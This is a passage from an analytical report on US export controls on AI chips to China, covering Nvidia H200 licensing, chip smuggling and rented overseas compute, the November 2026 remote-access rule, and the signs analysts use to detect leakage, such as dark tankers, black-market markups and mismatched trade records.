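On 1 December, Huang told members of Congress that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. He also declined to stand by his earlier denials, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*. The headline goes too far, since Huang does not say in the quoted testimony that Nvidia itself sold or smuggled the chips. He mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. His testimony therefore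 does not help estimate the scale of smuggling.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is a third of China's AI compute, which is the share that matters for the purpose of the controls. It is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, so "a drop in the bucket" may be a fair description in relation to Nvidia's worldwide business.

Nvidia could argue more strongly that large-scale diversion is unproven in court, since most of the known quantities are allegations and more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate is for undetected smuggling. But limiting the estimate to proven cases would mean assuming that every undecided allegation is false and that investigators have missed nothing. The gap in the Malaysian trade records alone makes that very unlikely.

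## Changes in the chip rules, rented access and the tools of enforcement

Besides using smuggled chips, Chinese companies can buy whichever American chips Washington currently allows or rent them in other countries. ChinaTalk's figures imply that they were renting almost 1 million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2025, about twice as many as smugglers had brought into China by then. How much they can buy or rent depends on US rules, and the United States made at least four major changes to these rules between April 2025 and November 2026.

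### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the move as an important bargaining chip in the tariff dispute with Beijing. In July, according to S&P Global, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected in a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He argued that Nvidia could make H20s in numbers that Chinese competitors could not match, so a restriction would not simply send buyers to domestic chips. He cited an official estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, which is far fewer than the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China has.

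That December, President Trump agreed to release the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's peak computing power. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that his decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The new policy came with many conditions. Exporters had to screen their customers and have the chips tested independently in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Routing the chips from Taiwan through the United States let the US government collect a 25% tariff. China could import no more than half the number sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

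Nvidia sold no H200 chips to China for months. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that there had been no sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave senators the same answer in April, according to Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed that shipments had begun but called them "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. The later figures in the table come from Nvidia's results and from Stan (2026), *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

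| Period in 2026 | Licensed sales to China | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| To May | None, although about ten buyers had approval | 0% |
| Quarter to 26 July | Under $0.9 billion | Under 1% |
| Quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |
| From 17 November | Nvidia says it is no longer shipping | – |

At $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 48,000 to 80,000 H200s. Grunewald's estimate that about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November is a little lower, probably because Beijing was holding up chips. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

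The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, more than five times all the licensed sales that Nvidia has reported. Nvidia may not count a sale until the buyer takes delivery, or the figure may be too high. If the figure is right, the stockpile has almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS these chips have already been exported to China. China's own policy of reducing its dependence on American technology is keeping them from mainland companies.

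Demand does not explain the timing of these decisions well. Chinese companies wanted more chips both when Washington tightened the rules and when it loosened them. Nvidia did not need the revenue either. Stan reports that its $108 billion forecast for the quarter to October assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. Huang's argument was about the longer term. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country. The oil waivers of March 2026 followed a price jump within days, whereas the chip decisions followed lobbying and negotiations with Beijing.

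### Do legal sales replace smuggling?

A buyer who can get a licensed chip has little reason to pay a smuggler. If Nvidia charges its ordinary price and passes on the whole tariff, a smuggler can't charge such a buyer a markup much above 25%. With handling costs of 10% and no fine, authorities would then have to intercept only 12% of shipments to make smuggling unprofitable, compared with 27% at the 50% markup that Chinese buyers paid in 2025. Black-market demand seemed to fall when the United States allowed H20 sales again, which is some evidence for this effect.

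But a lower price also leads Chinese companies to buy more chips in total. Becker and his co-authors argued that taxing legal sales could cut consumption by more than enforcement would. That works only if the tax raises the price above what smugglers charge. Where smugglers charge a 50% markup, a 25% tariff on legal sales lowers the price and increases consumption, unless the limit on volume keeps most buyers out. Those buyers would then still have to turn to smugglers.

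Critics see licensed H200 sales as leakage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that they give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, under conditions that are difficult to audit and enforce. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) objects even to small quantities. A licensed H200 is plainly leakage under the 2022 rule, which was meant to deny China this class of chip, but not under the January 2026 policy, which allows sales to approved buyers. Either way, the chip counts toward estimates of how much compute China has.

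Much of the smuggling would also continue despite the sales. About half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s, which are much more powerful than the H200 and remain off limits. The most important buyers to exclude, such as military laboratories, cannot get a licence and would still use smugglers. Licensed sales even make smuggling harder to detect, since an expensive server arriving in China may now be legal.

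The figures for 2026 do not settle the matter, because Beijing kept the legal trade too small for a fair test. Nvidia's licensed sales came to less than $3.3 billion by late October. Nanos and colleagues estimate that at least $11 billion worth of suspicious servers reached China during the year, so smuggling evidently continued.

Another argument for the sales is that they keep China dependent on American technology. Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman, said they would let the United States "continue to be the standard", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Chinese officials also understood that the sales could create dependence. The same report says an executive of China's semiconductor industry association urged companies to be cautious about ordering H200s, and the authorities had earlier summoned Nvidia over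 alleged tracking and remote-control risks in the H20. If China lets in only as many American chips as it needs while its own industry catches up, it is unlikely to become dependent in the way McCormick hopes.

### Renting instead of buying

In January 2009, and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that an export happens when hardware, software code or controlled technology leaves the country. A customer in Shenzhen who uses a data centre in Malaysia sends it data and a program and receives results, but no chips or controlled code.

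From November 2023, a Chinese company needed a licence to own restricted chips abroad, but a Malaysian or Singaporean operator could own them without one and generally rent them to that company. Even firms that the United States had blacklisted could rent chips this way. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the example of iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties.

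By ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese companies rented about 35% of the computing power available to them at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips could make up roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). The two figures are similar, but the second is a forecast made before the new rule.

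Before BIS closed the gap, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly bring remote access under export control. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology described cloud access as a path of least resistance for companies that could not import the chips.

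Renting gives the enforcing government an advantage because access lasts only as long as the operator provides it. Investigators can still stop a forbidden rental that they discover two years late, whereas a smuggled chip is usually beyond reach by the time they find out about it. A data centre with thousands of chips, a large electricity supply and regular invoices is also much easier to find than a pallet of servers.

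### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) acknowledges. The timing was political. Huang had just resigned from Nvidia after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the Commerce Department was rushing to appear tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Trump was also about to meet Xi, and he often announces technology restrictions before such meetings. The H20 restriction lasted only about three months, so this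 rule may not be permanent either.

**Licences for five countries.** Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in the five countries. But *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence.

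Court cases and trade records provide plenty of evidence of smuggling through Malaysia and Singapore, at least. Smugglers who name a buyer in either country now need a licence, but they can switch to other countries, such as India, through which C4ADS has already traced shipments. They can also try to use the exemption. The alleged networks in Texas and Florida worked through American companies, so a smuggler with an American front company might claim to be equipping that company's data centre in Malaysia. Officials can catch this only if they compare the exporters' reports with what is in the data centre.

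BIS also left little time for a rush like the one in the Super Micro case. The rule took effect three days after its release, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

The second part of the rule applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS gets around its own 2009 advice by controlling the supply of chips to the operators, rather than by declaring that renting is a form of export.

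The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

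or about 95 servers. With B200s, it would be about 300 chips in 38 servers.

That is little by the standards of AI developers. In three months at 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of what analysts think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A Chinese company that wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents without a licence would need to spread them over more than 130 data centres.

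According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance work between them as a single system. A company could hardly split the training of a large model between unconnected sites, but it could use them to answer users' questions, because a few servers can hold a complete copy of a model and run it on their own. The control will therefore probably restrict training more than the running of finished models. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and it will be hard to tell from outside what a rented chip is calculating.

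The rule still depends on what suppliers know. Johnson quotes its requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners. An operator will presumably ask customers who owns them and keep the answers on file, much as shipowners do with statements about the price of oil. Those answers can quickly become outdated if a company changes hands, as Megaspeed did in 2023.

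**Existing services.** Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". Many of these operators acquired their chips when renting them out was legal, so BIS's main threat is to cut off their future supply. An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has good reason to comply, but one that has finished expanding could keep its Chinese customers and accept the risk.

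### Objections and first reactions

Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster, whose clients include affected companies, expects disputes over the threshold and how BIS decides that data centres are linked. An operator with several sites may have to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals "contestable". BIS had told companies for years that cloud computing was not an export, and an operator that relied on this advice will resent any suggestion that it broke the law.

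Another complaint concerns the cost of checking customers. Normally, a foreign-made product falls outside American export rules if it contains only a small share of American parts. The new control has no such exception, so everyone who resells or moves a server has to consider who will eventually use it. Similar objections from industry and allied governments succeeded against the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for much of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and formally abolished most of it with the November rule.

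Chinese companies reacted at once. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to Chan. Alibaba warned that it could affect plans for data centres abroad. Executives usually reassure investors, so these admissions are reasonably good evidence that the companies were renting a lot of computing power and expect to lose some of it. But Lau might have welcomed an outside explanation for delays, and neither company said how much it could lose. The Chinese government called the rule "economic coercion".

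If the rule works, it will increase demand for smuggled chips. Chinese companies were renting nearly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they lost all of that and tried to replace a tenth of it through smugglers, they would need almost 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. The rented chips are already in South-East Asia, and their operators are about to lose their best customers. Some will find new tenants, but others may be tempted to sell the chips. Any assessment of the rule should therefore look at both smuggling and rentals.

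It is too early for such an assessment. The deadline for existing services has not passed, and even an honest operator may spend months waiting for a licence.

### Who will enforce it

BIS now has to review the customers of data centres around the world, as well as chip exports to five more countries. It is a small agency. Congress raised its 2026 budget by 23%, according to Morrison Foerster, to about $235 million. The Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted servers worth more than twice that amount in about three weeks of 2025.

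The government wanted another $215 million for 2027, which would nearly double the budget. Kessler defended this request at a hearing in July 2026 and called his own enforcement unit overburdened, according to Legis1. Members of Congress from both parties complained at the hearing about gaps in enforcement. Extra money takes time to have an effect because the agency has to recruit and train investigators.

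Licensing uses up enforcement resources, because officials have to check the conditions on every legal H200 sale and can't work on smuggling cases while they do. A ban is simpler to enforce than a license with many conditions, since under a ban any restricted chip found in China is evidence of a violation.

### Listings, prosecutions and permits

BIS traditionally responds to evasion by putting companies on the Entity List. Listing can hurt a large company with a reputation and regular suppliers, but a smuggler can abandon a shell company and register another. The defendants in the Los Angeles case allegedly founded their company, ALX Solutions, 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips they later exported. BIS needs far longer than that to investigate and list a company. Servers have serial numbers, but the Super Micro defendants allegedly put false ones on their replicas,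 so a list of suspect machines would be less reliable than a list of tankers.

BIS has also used the tool less than it could. Lawmakers at the July hearing were frustrated that additions to the list had stalled, according to Legis1. BIS also suspended its rule on listed companies' affiliates, and the suspension was due to run until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register. No study has measured how listings affect the flow of chips, but smugglers can replace a listed company quickly, which suggests that the effect is small.

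Prosecutions have taken some smugglers out of business, and a defendant who pleads guilty can provide evidence against others. But the Super Micro case suggests that prosecutions have been a poor deterrent so far. Penalties against established companies may work better, because those companies have money to lose, whereas a shell company can just close. In July 2025 a leading American supplier of chip-design software agreed to pay a $95 million penalty and forfeit another $45 million over exports to a listed Chinese organisation. A distributor that might have to pay that much has a reason to turn away a suspicious order.

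Asian governments could stop shipments that American officials never see. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. The suspicious servers that Nanos and colleagues traced to Malaysia in 2026 suggest that the permit has not closed the route. Smugglers who already lie about a shipment's destination have no reason to apply for a permit, so the rule works only if customs officers physically inspect shipments.

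Singapore has relied on its fraud laws. But after investigating Megaspeed, it chose not to prosecute the company's former executive Alice Huang and instead barred her from entering the country, according to a headline in Caixin. The United States can now push such governments to do more. In its November rule, it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and listings, Stan reports. BIS has not yet had time to carry out any of these threats.

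### Trackers and location verification

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought were at high risk of diversion. A tracker can show investigators a whole route, including warehouses they did not know about. But smugglers know about trackers and look for them, and because officials chose suspicious shipments, the results are a poor guide to the trade as a whole. Tracking a random sample of shipments would be more informative. If 20 out of 1,000 ended up in China, analysts could estimate that about 2% of all shipments did, without guessing a detection rate.

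Location verification would use each chip's own replies to check where it is. A trusted computer, for example in Kuala Lumpur, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so an exchange with a chip there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

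A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A chip in China therefore can't appear to be in Malaysia unless somebody extracts its key and has another computer answer in its place. The method is less useful near borders, because indirect routes and congestion on the internet can make a chip seem hundreds of kilometres further away than it is, even without tampering. No realistic measurement would therefore distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

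A chip that doesn't reply is a bigger problem, because it may be in China, but it may also be in storage, broken, or in a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet for security. A missing reply is only a reason to send an inspector, which again depends on BIS's capacity, though it would help inspectors choose where to go. With regular checks, a warehouse full of replicas would have failed within days, because a fake server has no key to sign a reply.

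Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that let customers check where their chips were, but installation was optional, and a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act would require companies to confirm that AI chips stay in authorised places. According to Chatham House, the bill was still going through Congress at the end of April 2026. Even if passed, it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China, because their owners could keep them offline or block the checks.

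Location verification is too new to judge. The physics is sound, but the method has not yet been tested against smugglers determined to defeat it. It also would not detect forbidden rentals, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. And it could make legal sales harder, because Beijing already suspects Nvidia of building tracking into its chips.

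## Signs that revealed leakage

Few AI chips report their own location yet, so most evidence of leakage is indirect. Analysts look for ships that disappear from tracking, prices that jump and trade records that don't match. To judge such an indicator, we need to know what it measures, how soon it appears after an illicit flow begins, how evaders adapt to it and how often it misleads.

### Ships that disappear

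Analysts track tankers using radio signals from the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A crew that wants to load Iranian oil unnoticed can switch off the transponder that sends these signals. *Charting the Uncharted* (Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the tanker *Roma*, whose signal was missing for more than 40% of 2023. A satellite image from August 2022 shows it loading at Kharg Island in Iran while its transponder was off.

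A crew can also leave the transponder on and broadcast a false position, so that the ship appears to be waiting off Oman while it loads in Iran. This leaves no gap in the ship's track, but false tracks often contain changes of speed or detours that make little sense for a real tanker.

Satellite radar can expose both tricks. It detects steel hulls by bouncing microwaves off them, so it works at night and through cloud. Analysts compare the hulls with the AIS positions broadcast at the same time to find ships that aren't broadcasting, as well as signals with no hull at the reported position, which are probably false. Radar shows a ship's size but not its name, so analysts need a photograph to identify it. Satellites also pass over any one place only at intervals, and detailed images are expensive.

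Many cargoes change ships on the way. In a ship-to-ship transfer, two tankers lie side by side and one pumps its oil into the other. The second tanker can then arrive in China without having been near Iran. Such transfers are often legal, so analysts look for pairs of ships that stopped broadcasting their positions at the same time.

### An estimate of the hidden trade

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tried to measure this trade worldwide from 2017 to 2023, using more than 330 million AIS records from about 2,160 crude tankers a year. They had no reliable list of offenders to train an algorithm on, so they used K-means clustering, which groups similar ships without labeled examples.

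The first step is to score every voyage. A voyage gets a 1 if it starts or ends in Iran, Syria, North Korea, Venezuela or Russia after sanctions on that country began. Other voyages are checked for two suspicious signs. One is a long gap in the ship's signal during which it could have visited such a port or met another silent ship. The other is slow, erratic or roundabout movement. A voyage with both signs gets a 1, and a voyage with only one gets 0.5.

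To find possible transfers, they extend the two ships' last known courses until they cross, and assume the ships met there halfway through the period when both were silent. Suppose one tanker is silent from hour 0 to hour 60 and another from hour 20 to hour 80. Both are silent from hour 20 to hour 60, so the meeting would be at hour 40. If the crossing point is 200 nautical miles from where the first tanker vanished and 100 from where it reappeared, it needed to average

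200 ÷ 40 = 5 knots on the way there, and 100 ÷ 20 = 5 knots on the way back.

If 90% of the speeds in that year's records are higher than 5 knots, this gap scores 0.9, because the tanker could easily have made the detour. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation simplifies by assuming straight courses and constant speeds.

The algorithm then combines each ship's average score with its age, the size of its operator's fleet, the safety record of its flag and how often it sat idle. It divides the fleet into "dark" and "white" ships, and the economists add up the capacity of the dark ships that left Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Russia. They estimate that about 555 dark tankers, a quarter of the world's crude tankers, carried 9.3 million tonnes a month, or roughly 2.2 million barrels a day. The first version of the paper by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues gave an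 estimate of 7.8 million tonnes a month.

The economists describe the 9.3 million tonnes as nearly half of global seaborne crude exports, and also as 7% of all crude exports in the UN's trade database. The two figures can't both be right for the real trade, since the paper says that over three-quarters of crude travels by sea. If the 7% is right, the dark share of seaborne crude is at most about 9%. The UN's seaborne series is probably very incomplete. It fell by almost half in January 2023, which the economists attribute to the price cap, but a real loss of that size would have caused a huge price spike, and Brent was only $78 that March. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Dark Side of Shipping*, by one of the economists, more carefully says close to half of "officially recorded" seaborne exports, but few readers will realize how incomplete that record is.

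The estimated number of dark ships is also doubtful. The algorithm always sorts ships into two groups, even if hardly any are breaking the rules. Its estimate of the dark share of the fleet peaked at 29.7% in 2017, before the United States restored sanctions on Iran or sanctioned Venezuela's state oil company. The study also reports that Iran dominated the hidden trade that year, although the nuclear agreement still let it sell oil openly.

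The study leaves out about 700 crude tankers a year that send no signals at all, because it cannot reconstruct their voyages. Some are out of service, but others probably carry sanctioned oil, which would make the estimate too low. The study also assumes that every dark ship sails full, which pushes the estimate up, so the net error is unclear.

The study is less accurate about where the oil went. It does not identify India as a major buyer of Russian crude, although India was Russia's biggest new customer. The economists suggest that the oil reached India through countries such as Egypt. A simpler explanation is that India bought openly, which meant many of the tankers did not need to be hidden.

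Gaps in AIS transponder signals can miss shadow tankers carrying Russian oil. The price cap on Russian oil does not bind these tankers, so their crews can leave the transponder on, and analysts need ownership and insurance records to find them. Gaps are a better indicator for Iranian oil, because Iran's customers fear American penalties.

Innocent ships also stop sending signals. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found that in some years, dark and white ships had long gaps on similar shares of their voyages, partly because they count a gap as long if it exceeds 99% of the intervals between that ship's own signals. War makes the problem worse, because crews that fear attack have good reason to go silent. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) cites a report that commercial ships around the Strait of Hormuz were increasingly "going dark". When more ships are silent at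 once, it is easier to pair two of them by chance.

### Oil with a false origin

Customs records can reveal oil that ship trackers have lost. China reports no crude imports from Iran but increased imports from Malaysia, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. *China’s Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (Ayres and Tsering, 2025), a report by the staff of a US congressional commission, describes how Iranian front companies obtain false papers listing the oil as, for example, Malaysian.

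If China imports more Malaysian crude than Malaysia produces, some of it must come from elsewhere. Customs data cannot show whether the source is Iran, Venezuela or a legitimate supplier whose oil Malaysian traders stored and resold, but ship tracking can help identify it. Ayres and Tsering cite an estimate from United Against Nuclear Iran, an advocacy group, that China imported 1.6 million barrels a day from Iran in July 2025. The group combines AIS data with satellite images and cargo records. S&P Global gives the same figure for Iran's exports that year, though both estimates rely on similar tracking data.

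Customs totals usually appear within a few months, which is later than AIS signals but soon enough to detect a change of route. Evaders can respond by declaring a different country of origin, which moves the discrepancy but does not remove it.

### What smuggled chips cost

Chip smuggling can't be spotted from switched-off transponders, as oil smuggling by tanker can, but dealers have to quote prices to customers, and those prices can reveal leakage. Markups varied widely in the cases Epoch AI collected for 2024 and 2025. One broker's chips cost about $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million, while another's cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. Prices rose sharply in 2026.

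| Date | Product | Price in China | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Two brokers' bulk sales | $103 million and $230 million | 1.1 and 0.3 |
| Mid-2025 | B200 server | $489,000 | At least 0.5 |
| December 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | 0 to 0.4 |
| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | Roughly 1 to 2 |
| June 2026 | Used A100 server | Up to $82,000, triple the earlier price | No current list price |
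| Late November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | 4 to 5 |
| Early December 2026 | B300 server | $3 million | Roughly 3.5 to 4.5 |

The yuan prices come from TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The markups for the yuan prices assume an ordinary price of $400,000 to $570,000. The A100 price comes from James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports the $3.4 million price and says it is five to six times the American price.

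The latest quotes may exaggerate what buyers pay. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that a Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had long been out of stock. Yet a week earlier, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands of B300s had gone on sale after the new rule on remote access. Both reports can be true if brokers were advertising servers they did not yet have, or if most of the chips were outside China.

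Rental income also makes a $3 million price hard to justify. 方 reports that a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November. At that rate, a server with eight of them, rented out day and night, would earn about $500,000 a year and take six years to pay for itself, even with free electricity. A Chinese buyer would need to charge much more than the American rate or have an urgent use of its own.

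### What a high markup means

Tighter enforcement and stronger demand both raise the markup on smuggled chips, so a high markup could reflect either. A low markup may mean that smuggling is easy or that customers can buy legally again. To tell these explanations apart, we also need to know how many chips smugglers deliver.

| | Deliveries falling | Deliveries rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Markup rising** | Controls are restricting supply | Demand has grown |
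| **Markup falling** | Legal sales or domestic chips are replacing smuggled ones | Smuggling has become easier |

If supply and demand change together, the table shows only which change was larger. The best available measure of deliveries is China's monthly customs record of expensive server imports, minus the licensed sales that Nvidia reports. Deliveries should be counted in chips rather than dollars, because a higher price raises the value of a shipment even if the number of chips stays the same.

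In spring 2025 the markup was at least 50% while smugglers were moving record quantities, so strong demand is the more likely explanation. The June 2026 increase looks more like the result of restricted supply, and James links it to a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. But the estimates of smuggled chips for 2025 and 2026 cannot confirm that deliveries fell, because they cover different parts of the trade and do not show monthly changes.

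The tripling of A100 prices is further evidence of a shortage. Many of these machines were already in China, so seizures at the border would affect their price mainly by leading buyers who couldn't get newer chips to look for old ones. Growing demand for newer chips would have the same effect, so the A100 price also doesn't show whether supply had fallen or demand had grown.

方 reports that renting a B300 in China became almost 10% more expensive from the middle of November, while the American price fell by about 7% from October. A worldwide rise in demand for computing would have raised both prices, so the likely cause is the rule on remote access, which sent Chinese companies looking for chips at home. If so, the rule increased demand for smuggled chips, and the higher markup does not show that enforcement against smuggling improved.

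The interception rate is another reason for doubt. With handling costs of 10% and no fine, smugglers charging a markup of 4 would break even if authorities seized 78% of shipments. Nothing in the court cases suggests a rate near that. If customers really pay that markup, most of it is therefore profit for the few dealers who can still get the servers. That profit will attract competitors unless they too struggle to find supply.

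Oil discounts and chip prices are both ambiguous signs of leakage, but analysts can compare oil discounts with monthly export volumes. Journalists hear about chip prices within weeks, but chip quantities become clear much later. Dealers could also make chip prices harder to find by quoting them only to customers they know.

### When trade statistics disagree

In the first quarter of 2025, Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. March alone accounted for almost $2 billion. Smugglers were allegedly racing to beat a 13 May deadline, but legitimate data-centre companies had the same reason to hurry. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says Malaysia was on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026.

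A jump in imports could therefore reflect either construction or smuggling. The product category may also be too broad. 3DTested's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports a surge in a category that includes ordinary processors and complete computers as well as AI chips. Electricity use is a better check. If the $3.6 billion went to eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it bought about 72,000 chips, which would need roughly 144 megawatts at two kilowatts per chip. Analysts could look for data centres that began to draw that much power in the following months.

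Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can produce false alarms, although it seems more precise. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells 1,000 servers for $400 million to an American cloud company, which pays through its Singapore office. The servers fly to Singapore and continue by lorry to the company's data centre in Malaysia. Taiwan records an export to Singapore because its paperwork lists no other destination. Singapore records no import because the servers are only passing through. Malaysia records an import from Taiwan because the servers were made there.

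| Route | Exporter's record | Importer's record | Apparent discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Singapore | $400 million | $0 | $400 million missing |
| Taiwan to Malaysia | $0 | $400 million | $400 million unexplained |
| Both routes together | $400 million | $400 million | None |

An analyst would have to add up both routes to account for all the servers. One who looked only at Singapore would conclude that 1,000 had vanished, and the factory's accounts would seem to confirm this because they list sales by billing address and show $400 million of sales to Singapore. If Taiwan had classified the machines as computer parts and Malaysia as complete servers, the analyst would also have to combine the product categories.

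The gap of more than $3 billion between Malaysian and Chinese records could have similar causes, although the high prices of the servers that arrived in 2026 make smuggling a more likely explanation. Hong Kong also keeps separate trade statistics from mainland China, so licensed chips held there before crossing the border can look like a new flow.

Smugglers can also hide goods from searches of trade data by declaring them under a different category. The Wire China reports that Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards, each able to hold eight H100s, from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. A courier collected them in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The network allegedly declared its goods as ordinary computer parts, so a search of US export data for AI chips would probably have missed them.

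Records of individual shipments avoid some of these problems because they name the sender, the buyer and often the product. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used them to find six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. A Vietnamese company sent two of these, with 24 A100s in total, to Hong Kong in July and October 2024. The report came out seven months after the October shipment.

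The delay was longer for Megaspeed, a bigger buyer. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used commercial import records to expose its purchases about two years after the company split off from its Chinese parent. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions.

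### Buyers who publish their orders

Chinese public institutions often publish their tenders and contracts, even when these include chips the United States bars them from buying. In April 2024, about six months after BIS widened its chip rule, Reuters found ten Chinese buyers by reading hundreds of tender documents, according to investingLive's *Reuters have the report on China acquiring banned chips*. That August, C4ADS identified 12 state-affiliated buyers from more than 100,000 documents.

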